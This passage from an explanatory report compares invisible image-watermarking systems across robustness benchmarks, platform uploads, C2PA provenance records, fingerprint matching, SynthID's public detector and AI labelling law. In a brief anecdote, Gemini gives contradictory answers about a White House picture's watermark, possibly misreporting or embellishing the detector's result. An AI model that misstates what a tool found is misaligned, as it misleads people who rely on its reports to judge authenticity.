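Benchmarks from outside the companies have a longer history. Kutter and Petitcolas proposed one in 1999 that defined edits and measures but tested no particular watermark. In *WARP*, Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026) consider WAVES, from 2024, the first substantial benchmark for the current generation of systems. WAVES applied 20 kinds of edits and attacks, but to only three watermarks. Gowal and colleagues criticise it for leaving out several kinds of noise.

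WARP, published in September 2026, covers 32 watermarks, 26 of which can mark finished pictures. SynthID isn't among them. The main tests use 1,000 photographs from one collection and 1,000 generated images from another. For watermarks with a payload, Abud and colleagues used the coin-flip formula to set the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.01%.

They checked that formula for TrustMark on 100,000 unmarked photographs. The extracted bits weren't perfectly random, but the formula's detection rates differed only slightly from those based on the photographs. This is much better evidence than the 85 pictures in the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, though it covers only one system.

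WARP includes two chains of ordinary edits. One imitates a social network user by adding noise, applying a popular colour filter and compressing at JPEG quality 50. The other imitates a photograph of a screen by shrinking the picture to 70%, compressing it, tilting it slightly, adding noise and compressing it again. Unlike PixelSeal's chain, neither includes a crop, so they test different weaknesses.

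Among watermarks added to finished pictures, StegaStamp and Robust-Wide were the most resilient overall. Across five collections of pictures, they misread 8 to 11% of their bits on average, while the classical DWT-DCT scheme misread about 34%. HiDDeN recovered its whole payload correctly less than 1% of the time.

### Where the rankings agree

The studies largely agree about which edits damage hidden data. Abud and colleagues found that many modern systems tolerate moderate JPEG compression, blur, brightness changes and small crops, which fits the nearly perfect scores in Google's noise and quality groups. A 30° rotation was the most damaging simple edit in WARP, and many watermarks that withstood everything else failed after it. DWSF, MaskWM and an older Fourier-based scheme did better because they can realign the picture, and PixelSeal was partly resistant because of its training.

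They also agree on some systems. Classical wavelet schemes do badly everywhere, and StegaStamp is consistently among the most visible watermarks. WARP, an independent test, supports at least part of the PixelSeal designers' claim, ranking it near the top when robustness is weighed against visible change. ChunkySeal, which carries four times PixelSeal's payload, was no more robust.

### Why the rankings differ

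StegaStamp is near the top in WARP but had one of the lower overall scores in Google's comparison, in large part because the two tests use different mixes of edits. Only 13 entries on WARP's list are ordinary edits or chains of them. Most of the rest are attempts to erase a watermark or to redraw the picture with a generative model, and a strong, visible watermark like StegaStamp's has an advantage against these. Google's list gives more weight to spatial edits, where StegaStamp is weak.

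Robust-Wide did very well in WARP, where edits with generative models count for a large part of the average, but it lost its payload after a crop or a flip in Tang and Bharati's tests. WARP's overall winner could therefore be a poor choice for a news agency worried mainly about crops.

Picture size affects the scores too. Abud and colleagues repeated their tests on collections ranging from 299 × 299 to 2,040 × 1,300 pixels. The average share of wrong bits fell from 20.8% on the smallest pictures to 14.7% on the largest. For JPEG compression at quality 50, it fell from 20% to 7%. Most extractors shrink a large picture before reading it, which averages out some of the damage. The order of the systems barely changed, but InvisMark's error rate varied by 10.5 percentage points between collections, while StegaStamp's varied by only 1.9.

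That sensitivity may partly explain InvisMark's contradictory results, since PixelSeal's designers used pictures of 1,280 pixels a side and Google used 512. Abud and colleagues also found that InvisMark's errors rose unusually fast under light compression. Its watermark is the faintest of those they tested, at about 50 decibels, so it can tolerate little weakening when a picture is small.

Test results sometimes depend more on the set-up than on the watermark. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) reports that TrustMark was detectable in only 942 of 1,097 marked pictures (85.9%) before any edit, and in 34.0% after a very light blur. In Google's comparison, TrustMark-Q was detectable in every unedited picture and nearly every one with reduced quality. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that it survived a stronger blur. The failures on unedited pictures suggest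 a fainter version of the watermark, unsuitable pictures or a fault in the procedure. TrustMark's own detection rule is stricter than Google's count of matching bits, but that can't explain these failures.

### What happens on real platforms

A simulated chain is only a guess at what a social network does to a picture. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), for example, imitates one round of sharing by shrinking a picture to 75%, compressing it at JPEG quality 70 and enlarging it again. It applies this cycle to 500 pictures marked with PixelSeal and counts a watermark as present if at least 192 of the 256 bits (75%) match, well above the 167 required by the one-in-a-million test.

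*Are Social Networks Watermarking Us or Are We (Unawarely) Watermarking Ourself?* (2020) examined 13 social networks and found that they generally added no watermarks of their own. It also tried several algorithms for watermarking pictures before uploading them.

More recent measurements differ on how much damage an upload does. *Stego Battlefield* (2026) found that X and Instagram added no further compression and that hidden data remained readable after download. Facebook compressed the pictures more heavily, and the researchers could not recover the payload from any of them. Those tests covered steganography, which often resists compression much less than a watermark does.

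*SpecGuard* reports better results for its own watermark of the same name, which is built to withstand editing. After an upload, 97% of the bits were still correct on Facebook, 98% on Instagram and 97% on WhatsApp. The PSNR was 48.6 decibels for Facebook and Instagram and 42.1 for WhatsApp, so WhatsApp probably changed the pictures more.

Even these losses matter to someone who needs the whole payload. At 97% accuracy, a 64-bit payload, the shortest the designers tried, would have about two wrong bits per picture. If errors were independent, only 14% of 64-bit payloads and 2% of 128-bit payloads would survive intact without error correction.

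Upload tests also go out of date when a platform changes its software, and their results can depend on the file, since a site may leave a small picture unchanged but shrink a large photograph to its maximum width. The agency would learn more by uploading its own marked photographs at their usual size, downloading them and repeating the test every few months. It should also crop some of them first, because a test with whole pictures doesn't measure the effect of edits people make before posting.

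The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes* describes a Reuters analysis in which Meta's deployed detector failed to recognise images from Meta's own generator after cropping. Meta replied that the detector was still a preview and that the signal "may be lost if an image is heavily cropped". On its website, Meta says the detector can identify its images even after a crop, but gives no limit that a user could check.

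Reports about SynthID on social networks are anecdotal. The Intercept (2026) saved a picture that the White House had posted on X and asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether the picture carried the watermark. The chatbot gave contradictory answers. This one case doesn't show whether the upload had damaged a watermark or the chatbot had misreported the detector's result.

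## What the results mean for tracing where images come from

In tracing a picture, a watermark's short payload is useful mainly because it can lead to a longer record stored somewhere else.

### From a signed record to a stripped copy and back

The best-known standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. It calls the record a manifest. A manifest states who made a file and how they edited it, and carries a digital signature. Suppose the news agency prepares its harbour photograph for publication under this standard. Its software could work in this order:

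1. It gives the photograph a number and embeds the number as a watermark.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the marked picture.
3. It writes a manifest that contains the photographer's name, the date, the edits so far, the number and the fingerprint.
4. It adds a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if even one byte of the picture data changes.
5. It signs the manifest, attaches it to the file and stores a copy in an online repository.

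The hash is the manifest's "hard binding" to the file, and the number and the fingerprint are its "soft bindings". As Kazempourradi and colleagues explain, each soft binding in a manifest includes the name of an algorithm and the value it produced.

The social network discards the manifest when it compresses the picture. Months later, a checker runs the extractor on the copy to read the number in the watermark, sends that number to the repository through a standard query interface, and gets the manifest back. If the watermark is unreadable, the checker can compute a fingerprint of the copy and ask the repository for the closest match.

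The recovered manifest has a valid signature, but its hash doesn't match the edited copy. The signature therefore proves only what the agency said about its original. The soft binding is evidence, but not proof, that the copy came from that original, and the C2PA standard forbids using it as a hard binding.

A stripped copy also doesn't show which algorithm marked it. In September 2026, C2PA's list of approved algorithms had 53 entries, 44 of them watermarks and nine fingerprints. A checker who knows nothing about a picture may have to try many of them, and each attempt adds some risk of a false match.

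### What payload length allows

A yes-or-no watermark shows only that a picture passed through a particular company's embedder. A slightly longer payload can also distinguish between that company's products or customers. Gowal and colleagues adapt SynthID's payload in this way for different generative models, users and deployments.

To identify a single picture, the payload has to hold a registry number. A 32-bit payload allows 4.3 billion numbers, more than any news agency needs, but the unused numbers matter too. If an extractor returns random bits, the chance that they happen to form a registered number is

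N / 2ᵇ

for N registered pictures and b bits. With a million pictures, that is one in 4,300 for 32 bits and one in 2.3 trillion for TrustMark's 61 data bits. A long payload therefore lets the registry reject nearly all random readings.

Length also matters if many organisations draw random numbers without a central office to assign them. For N pictures with b-bit numbers, the expected number of pairs that share a number is about N² / 2ᵇ⁺¹. For 180 billion pictures, 61 bits would give about 7,000 such pairs. With 100 bits, the chance of even one pair would be about one in 80 million.

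A registry can shut down, so putting a digital signature in the watermark itself would be useful. Anyone with the agency's public key could then check the payload without contacting a server. A common type of signature takes 512 bits, twice PixelSeal's payload. ChunkySeal embeds 1,024 bits, and 93.4% of them were read correctly after JPEG compression at quality 75. By the earlier capacity formula, that leaves at most 665 usable bits, enough for a signature and a message of about 150 bits. On the small Kodak photographs, accuracy was 78.9%, which lowers the limit to about 260 bits, too few for the signature.

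It is also unclear what the agency should sign. If it signs only the number, the signature stays valid when the same payload appears in a different picture. Signing the exact pixels wouldn't work, because compression changes them. The agency could sign a fingerprint of the picture, but the checker would then have to decide how close a match to accept.

### When marked pictures are rare

Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to check most of the pictures shared on the web eventually. If few of those pictures carry the watermark, even a small false positive rate produces many false reports. The share of reports that are correct is

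p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · f)

where p is the share of pictures that carry the watermark, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate.

Suppose a website checks a million pictures, 1% of them watermarked, with a detector that finds 99% of watermarks. The detector correctly reports 9,900 of the 10,000 watermarked pictures. The number of false reports depends on how often it wrongly flags the other 990,000.

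| False positive rate | Correct reports | False reports | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | 9,900 | 58,410 | 14% |
| 2.1% | 9,900 | 20,790 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |
| One in a million | 9,900 | 1 | 99.99% |

The two highest rates are TrustMark's best results in the open-licence benchmark, one counted per picture and the other per reading. The lowest rate is the benchmark's limit for matching an expected payload.

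The same detector can be good enough for someone who checks only suspicious pictures. If half of those pictures carry the watermark, 94% of the detector's positive results are correct even with a false positive rate of 5.9%. A journalist might accept that as a first indication, but a website that labels every upload automatically could not.

According to the formula for random readings, looking up a long number in a registry removes nearly all of these errors. Kazempourradi and colleagues also ran TrustMark on 18,000 altered copies of pictures that were neither marked nor registered. Its error-correcting decoder returned a valid string for 2.71% of them, or about 490 copies. The team did not compare those strings with the registered numbers, but a match would be very unlikely. A yes-or-no watermark has no number to look up, so its detector needs a very low false positive rate on its own.

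### Watermarks and fingerprints on the same copies

An agency can fingerprint its whole archive, including pictures it released years ago without a watermark. But every lookup compares the copy with all registered pictures, so the expected number of false matches per lookup is N · p, where N is the number of pictures and p is the probability of a false match per comparison. If p is one in ten million, a registry of 100,000 pictures gives a false match about once in 100 lookups, while a registry of ten million gives an average of one per lookup. To reduce the larger registry's rate to one in 100 lookups, p would have to be one in a billion, which is lower than the benchmark could measure.

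Kazempourradi and colleagues used TrustMark-Q to watermark product photographs from an online marketplace, altered the photographs, and tried to identify each copy by its watermark and by several fingerprints. The watermark gave the correct number for 62% of the copies. The table shows what each fingerprint added, with its threshold set for one false match in ten million comparisons.

| Fingerprint | Identified by fingerprint | Identified by watermark or fingerprint |
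|---|---|---|
| ISC21 winner | 76% | 78% |
| SSCD | 68% | 72% |
| DINOv2-S | 61% | 69% |
| PDQ | 49% | 64% |
| ISCC | 47% | 66% |

The ISC21 winner and SSCD are neural networks trained to recognise copies, but their training data was licensed only for non-commercial use. DINOv2-S is a general-purpose image network that companies may use commercially. Meta's PDQ and the international standard ISCC compute short codes from coarse patterns of light and dark.

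Together, the watermark and the DINOv2-S fingerprint identified 69% of the copies. They would have identified 85% if they had failed independently, but many edits caused both to fail. Neither handled large crops, rotations of 15° or more, or copies pasted into a screenshot or onto another photograph. The watermark did better with noise, text overlays, perspective changes and simulated rephotographing. The fingerprint did better with meme layouts, added margins, skewing and a 5° rotation.

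These percentages give each tested edit equal weight, so they don't predict how many copies a checker could identify on a social network, where compression is far more common than a 15° rotation. Product photographs also tend to have plain white backgrounds, unlike most news pictures.

Fingerprints can identify more originals when a person reviews the results. In the benchmark's main fingerprint test, with almost 99,000 registered pictures, DINOv2-S ranked the correct original first for 88% of altered copies, but only 61% passed the strict threshold. Software that reports matches automatically has to reject the rest, but a journalist could look at the top candidate and recognise the same scene.

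Similar originals are a harder problem. The product catalogue contained near-copies, such as one design printed on different phone cases. When the team counted these as separate pictures, every fingerprint's detection rate fell to 24% or less, because the threshold had to be strict enough to tell them apart. An agency that registers several frames taken within the same second would probably have the same problem. It could group those frames under one entry, but a match would then identify the group, not which frame in it.

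Anyone can read a manifest, so storing fingerprints there also reveals something about the pictures. The team trained a network to turn fingerprints back into small thumbnails, which showed recognisable colours, layouts and kinds of object. A network trained with the wrong key recovered nothing useful from a version of DINOv2-S scrambled with a secret key.

### How a watermark can change a fingerprint

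An agency that uses both methods has to add the watermark before it computes the fingerprint. Otherwise, the published picture may no longer match its own registry entry. This happened to 62.0% of the marked pictures with ISCC, 17.7% with SSCD, 5.7% with DINOv2-S and 0.3% with PDQ.

The likely cause is that ISCC trims plain borders before computing its code. Trimming helps match a picture to its original after someone adds a margin. But a watermark leaves faint traces in a white background, which can change where the trimming stops and so shift the whole picture in the image used to compute the code. Photographs without plain borders would probably be affected less.

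The error carries over to later copies. ISCC identified 47% of altered copies when the registry held fingerprints of the marked pictures, but only 19% when it held fingerprints of the unmarked originals. Fingerprinting the marked picture, as in the agency's procedure above, avoids this problem.

### Origin and integrity

Suppose someone uses a generative editor to turn the fishing harbour into a container port, and the agency's number survives. A checker can still use the number to find the original photograph, and comparing the two images makes the change obvious. This is a strong argument for watermarks that survive such edits, since tracing a picture matters most when somebody has changed what it shows.

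The surviving number can also mislead viewers. If a website reads it and displays only the agency's name, the agency appears to vouch for a picture of a port it never photographed. A more robust watermark makes this more likely, because the number survives heavier edits.

Watermarks from AI companies might also lead people to dismiss real photographs as fake. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, the detector's result doesn't distinguish a picture that AI made from one that AI only edited. A real photograph from which someone removed a lamp post with Google's software could therefore get the same result as an image made entirely by AI.

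Much of the conflict disappears if the checking software shows the stored original next to the copy, rather than just a name. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend treating a match as a pointer to a possible manifest, which still needs confirmation, and never as evidence that the picture is authentic. They add that neither watermarks nor fingerprints can withstand a knowledgeable attacker.

Some extractors can also help locate an edit. WAM reads the watermark pixel by pixel, so a boat pasted into an image could show up as a gap. But a generative editor that redraws the whole frame may erase the watermark from parts that look unchanged, or may reproduce it in new content if trained to preserve it. A gap therefore suggests an edit but doesn't reliably outline it, and an unbroken watermark doesn't prove that nothing has changed.

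Comparing the copy with the stored original is more direct. Kazempourradi and colleagues aligned edited product photographs with their originals by matching distinctive points, then marked the pixels that differed. They measured accuracy with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the software finds most of the edited pixels and flags few others. When they set the threshold to flag 1% of the pixels in unedited pictures, the average F1 was 0.75. It was 0.93 for replaced text and 0.84 for changed colours, but 0.56 for areas filled in by a neural network, partly because filling in a plain background well changes few pixels.

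In that test, the software was given the correct original. When it first had to find the original using DINOv2-S, the score fell to 0.69, and with ISCC it fell to 0.35. Both scores count every failed search as a failure to locate the edit.

Large edits make the search less likely to find the original. At a threshold that allowed a false match in 1% of lookups, SSCD matched 99% of pictures after edits that covered 1% of the area, but only 33% after edits that covered a quarter of it. A watermark that survives the edit could find the original in such cases. The repository has to store the picture as well as its manifest, or the checker will have nothing to compare with the copy.

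### SynthID's public detector

Google's SynthID is the largest known use of invisible watermarks. Its detector, announced in May 2025, began as a portal for a limited group of testers (Kohli, 2025, *SynthID Detector*). On 7 October 2026, Google opened it to everyone as a separate website (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). It recognises media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Google says that support for Apple will follow.

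By then, Constantin reports, Google had watermarked more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) put the total at just over 100 billion on 19 May 2026, which means it grew by roughly 570 million a day. Google's search engine, Gemini app and Chrome browser together handle more than a million requests a day to check for the watermark.

The website shows either "watermark detected" or "watermark not detected". According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, the site's guidance advises users to upload the best available copy, because heavy compression and editing make detection less accurate. In very rare cases, according to the same guidance, the detector can report a watermark in a file that never had one. Rijo found no published accuracy rates for the site. Google's test results for SynthID-O may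 not apply exactly to the public service.

Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that the app's chatbot answers questions about an image by checking for the watermark and also using its own reasoning. This may help explain why The Intercept received contradictory answers about a picture from the White House, since a chatbot can word the same detector result in different ways or add its own guess.

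Companies increasingly combine watermarks with manifests. OpenAI adds both to images generated with ChatGPT, Codex and its API, reasoning that each makes up for the other's weakness. The Gemini app can also check for both, although Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that the watermark check covers only images from Google's own models.

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificially generated or manipulated. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but a later law postponed it to 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before that date. It doesn't apply to an agency that publishes an ordinary camera photograph.

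The Act requires the marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Kazempourradi and colleagues point out that the Act names no technique and sets no thresholds. It doesn't specify which edits a mark must survive, what share of marked pictures a detector must find, or how many false alarms are acceptable.

"As far as technically feasible" could still become a demanding standard. Several published systems survive a mild crop, so a provider whose watermark disappears after one may find it hard to argue that nothing better was possible. But a regulator would first have to decide which edits matter, since systems rank differently under different edits.

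*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the European Commission's code as a set of practical steps for meeting the Act's transparency duties. The code is voluntary, so it can't add a binding robustness standard. The law firm Jones Day still expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling AI-Generated*, 2026).

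California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as Senate Bill 942, uses stronger wording. It covers generative systems with more than a million monthly users and requires a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they create. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible, and the provider must offer a free tool that can detect it. A 2025 amendment set the starting date as 2 August 2026. Like the European law, the act doesn't specify which edits to test or a minimum detection rate.

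The Californian disclosure must identify the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and the individual item. It can do this directly or through a link to a permanent website. A watermark containing a registry number could therefore be enough, as long as the number leads to a web page with the rest of the information.

### Why finding no watermark proves little

A picture can lack a readable watermark for many reasons. It may come from a camera, from a company that uses another system, or from a generator that someone runs at home. It may be older than the watermark. Google also leaves some generated pictures unmarked on purpose, such as flat-coloured logos where the signal would be visible, according to *Explaining SynthID*.

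Editing may also have damaged the watermark. In a Reuters test, Meta's detector recognised all 40 original pictures but missed 22 of them after they were cropped to between a third and half of their original size (Vyas and Davis, 2026, *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped*). With so few pictures, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 38 to 71%, but even 38% is too high for a checker to treat a negative result as proof.

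Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 suspicious pictures. Half are AI-generated, and 60% of those started out with a watermark that the newsroom's detector can read. If crops like those in the Reuters test leave 45% of these watermarks readable, the detector flags 135 pictures. Of the other 865 pictures, 365 are AI-generated, so a negative result only lowers the chance that a picture is AI-generated from 50% to 42%. Even if the detector caught every watermark, 200 of the 700 pictures it didn't flag, or 29%, would be AI-generated.
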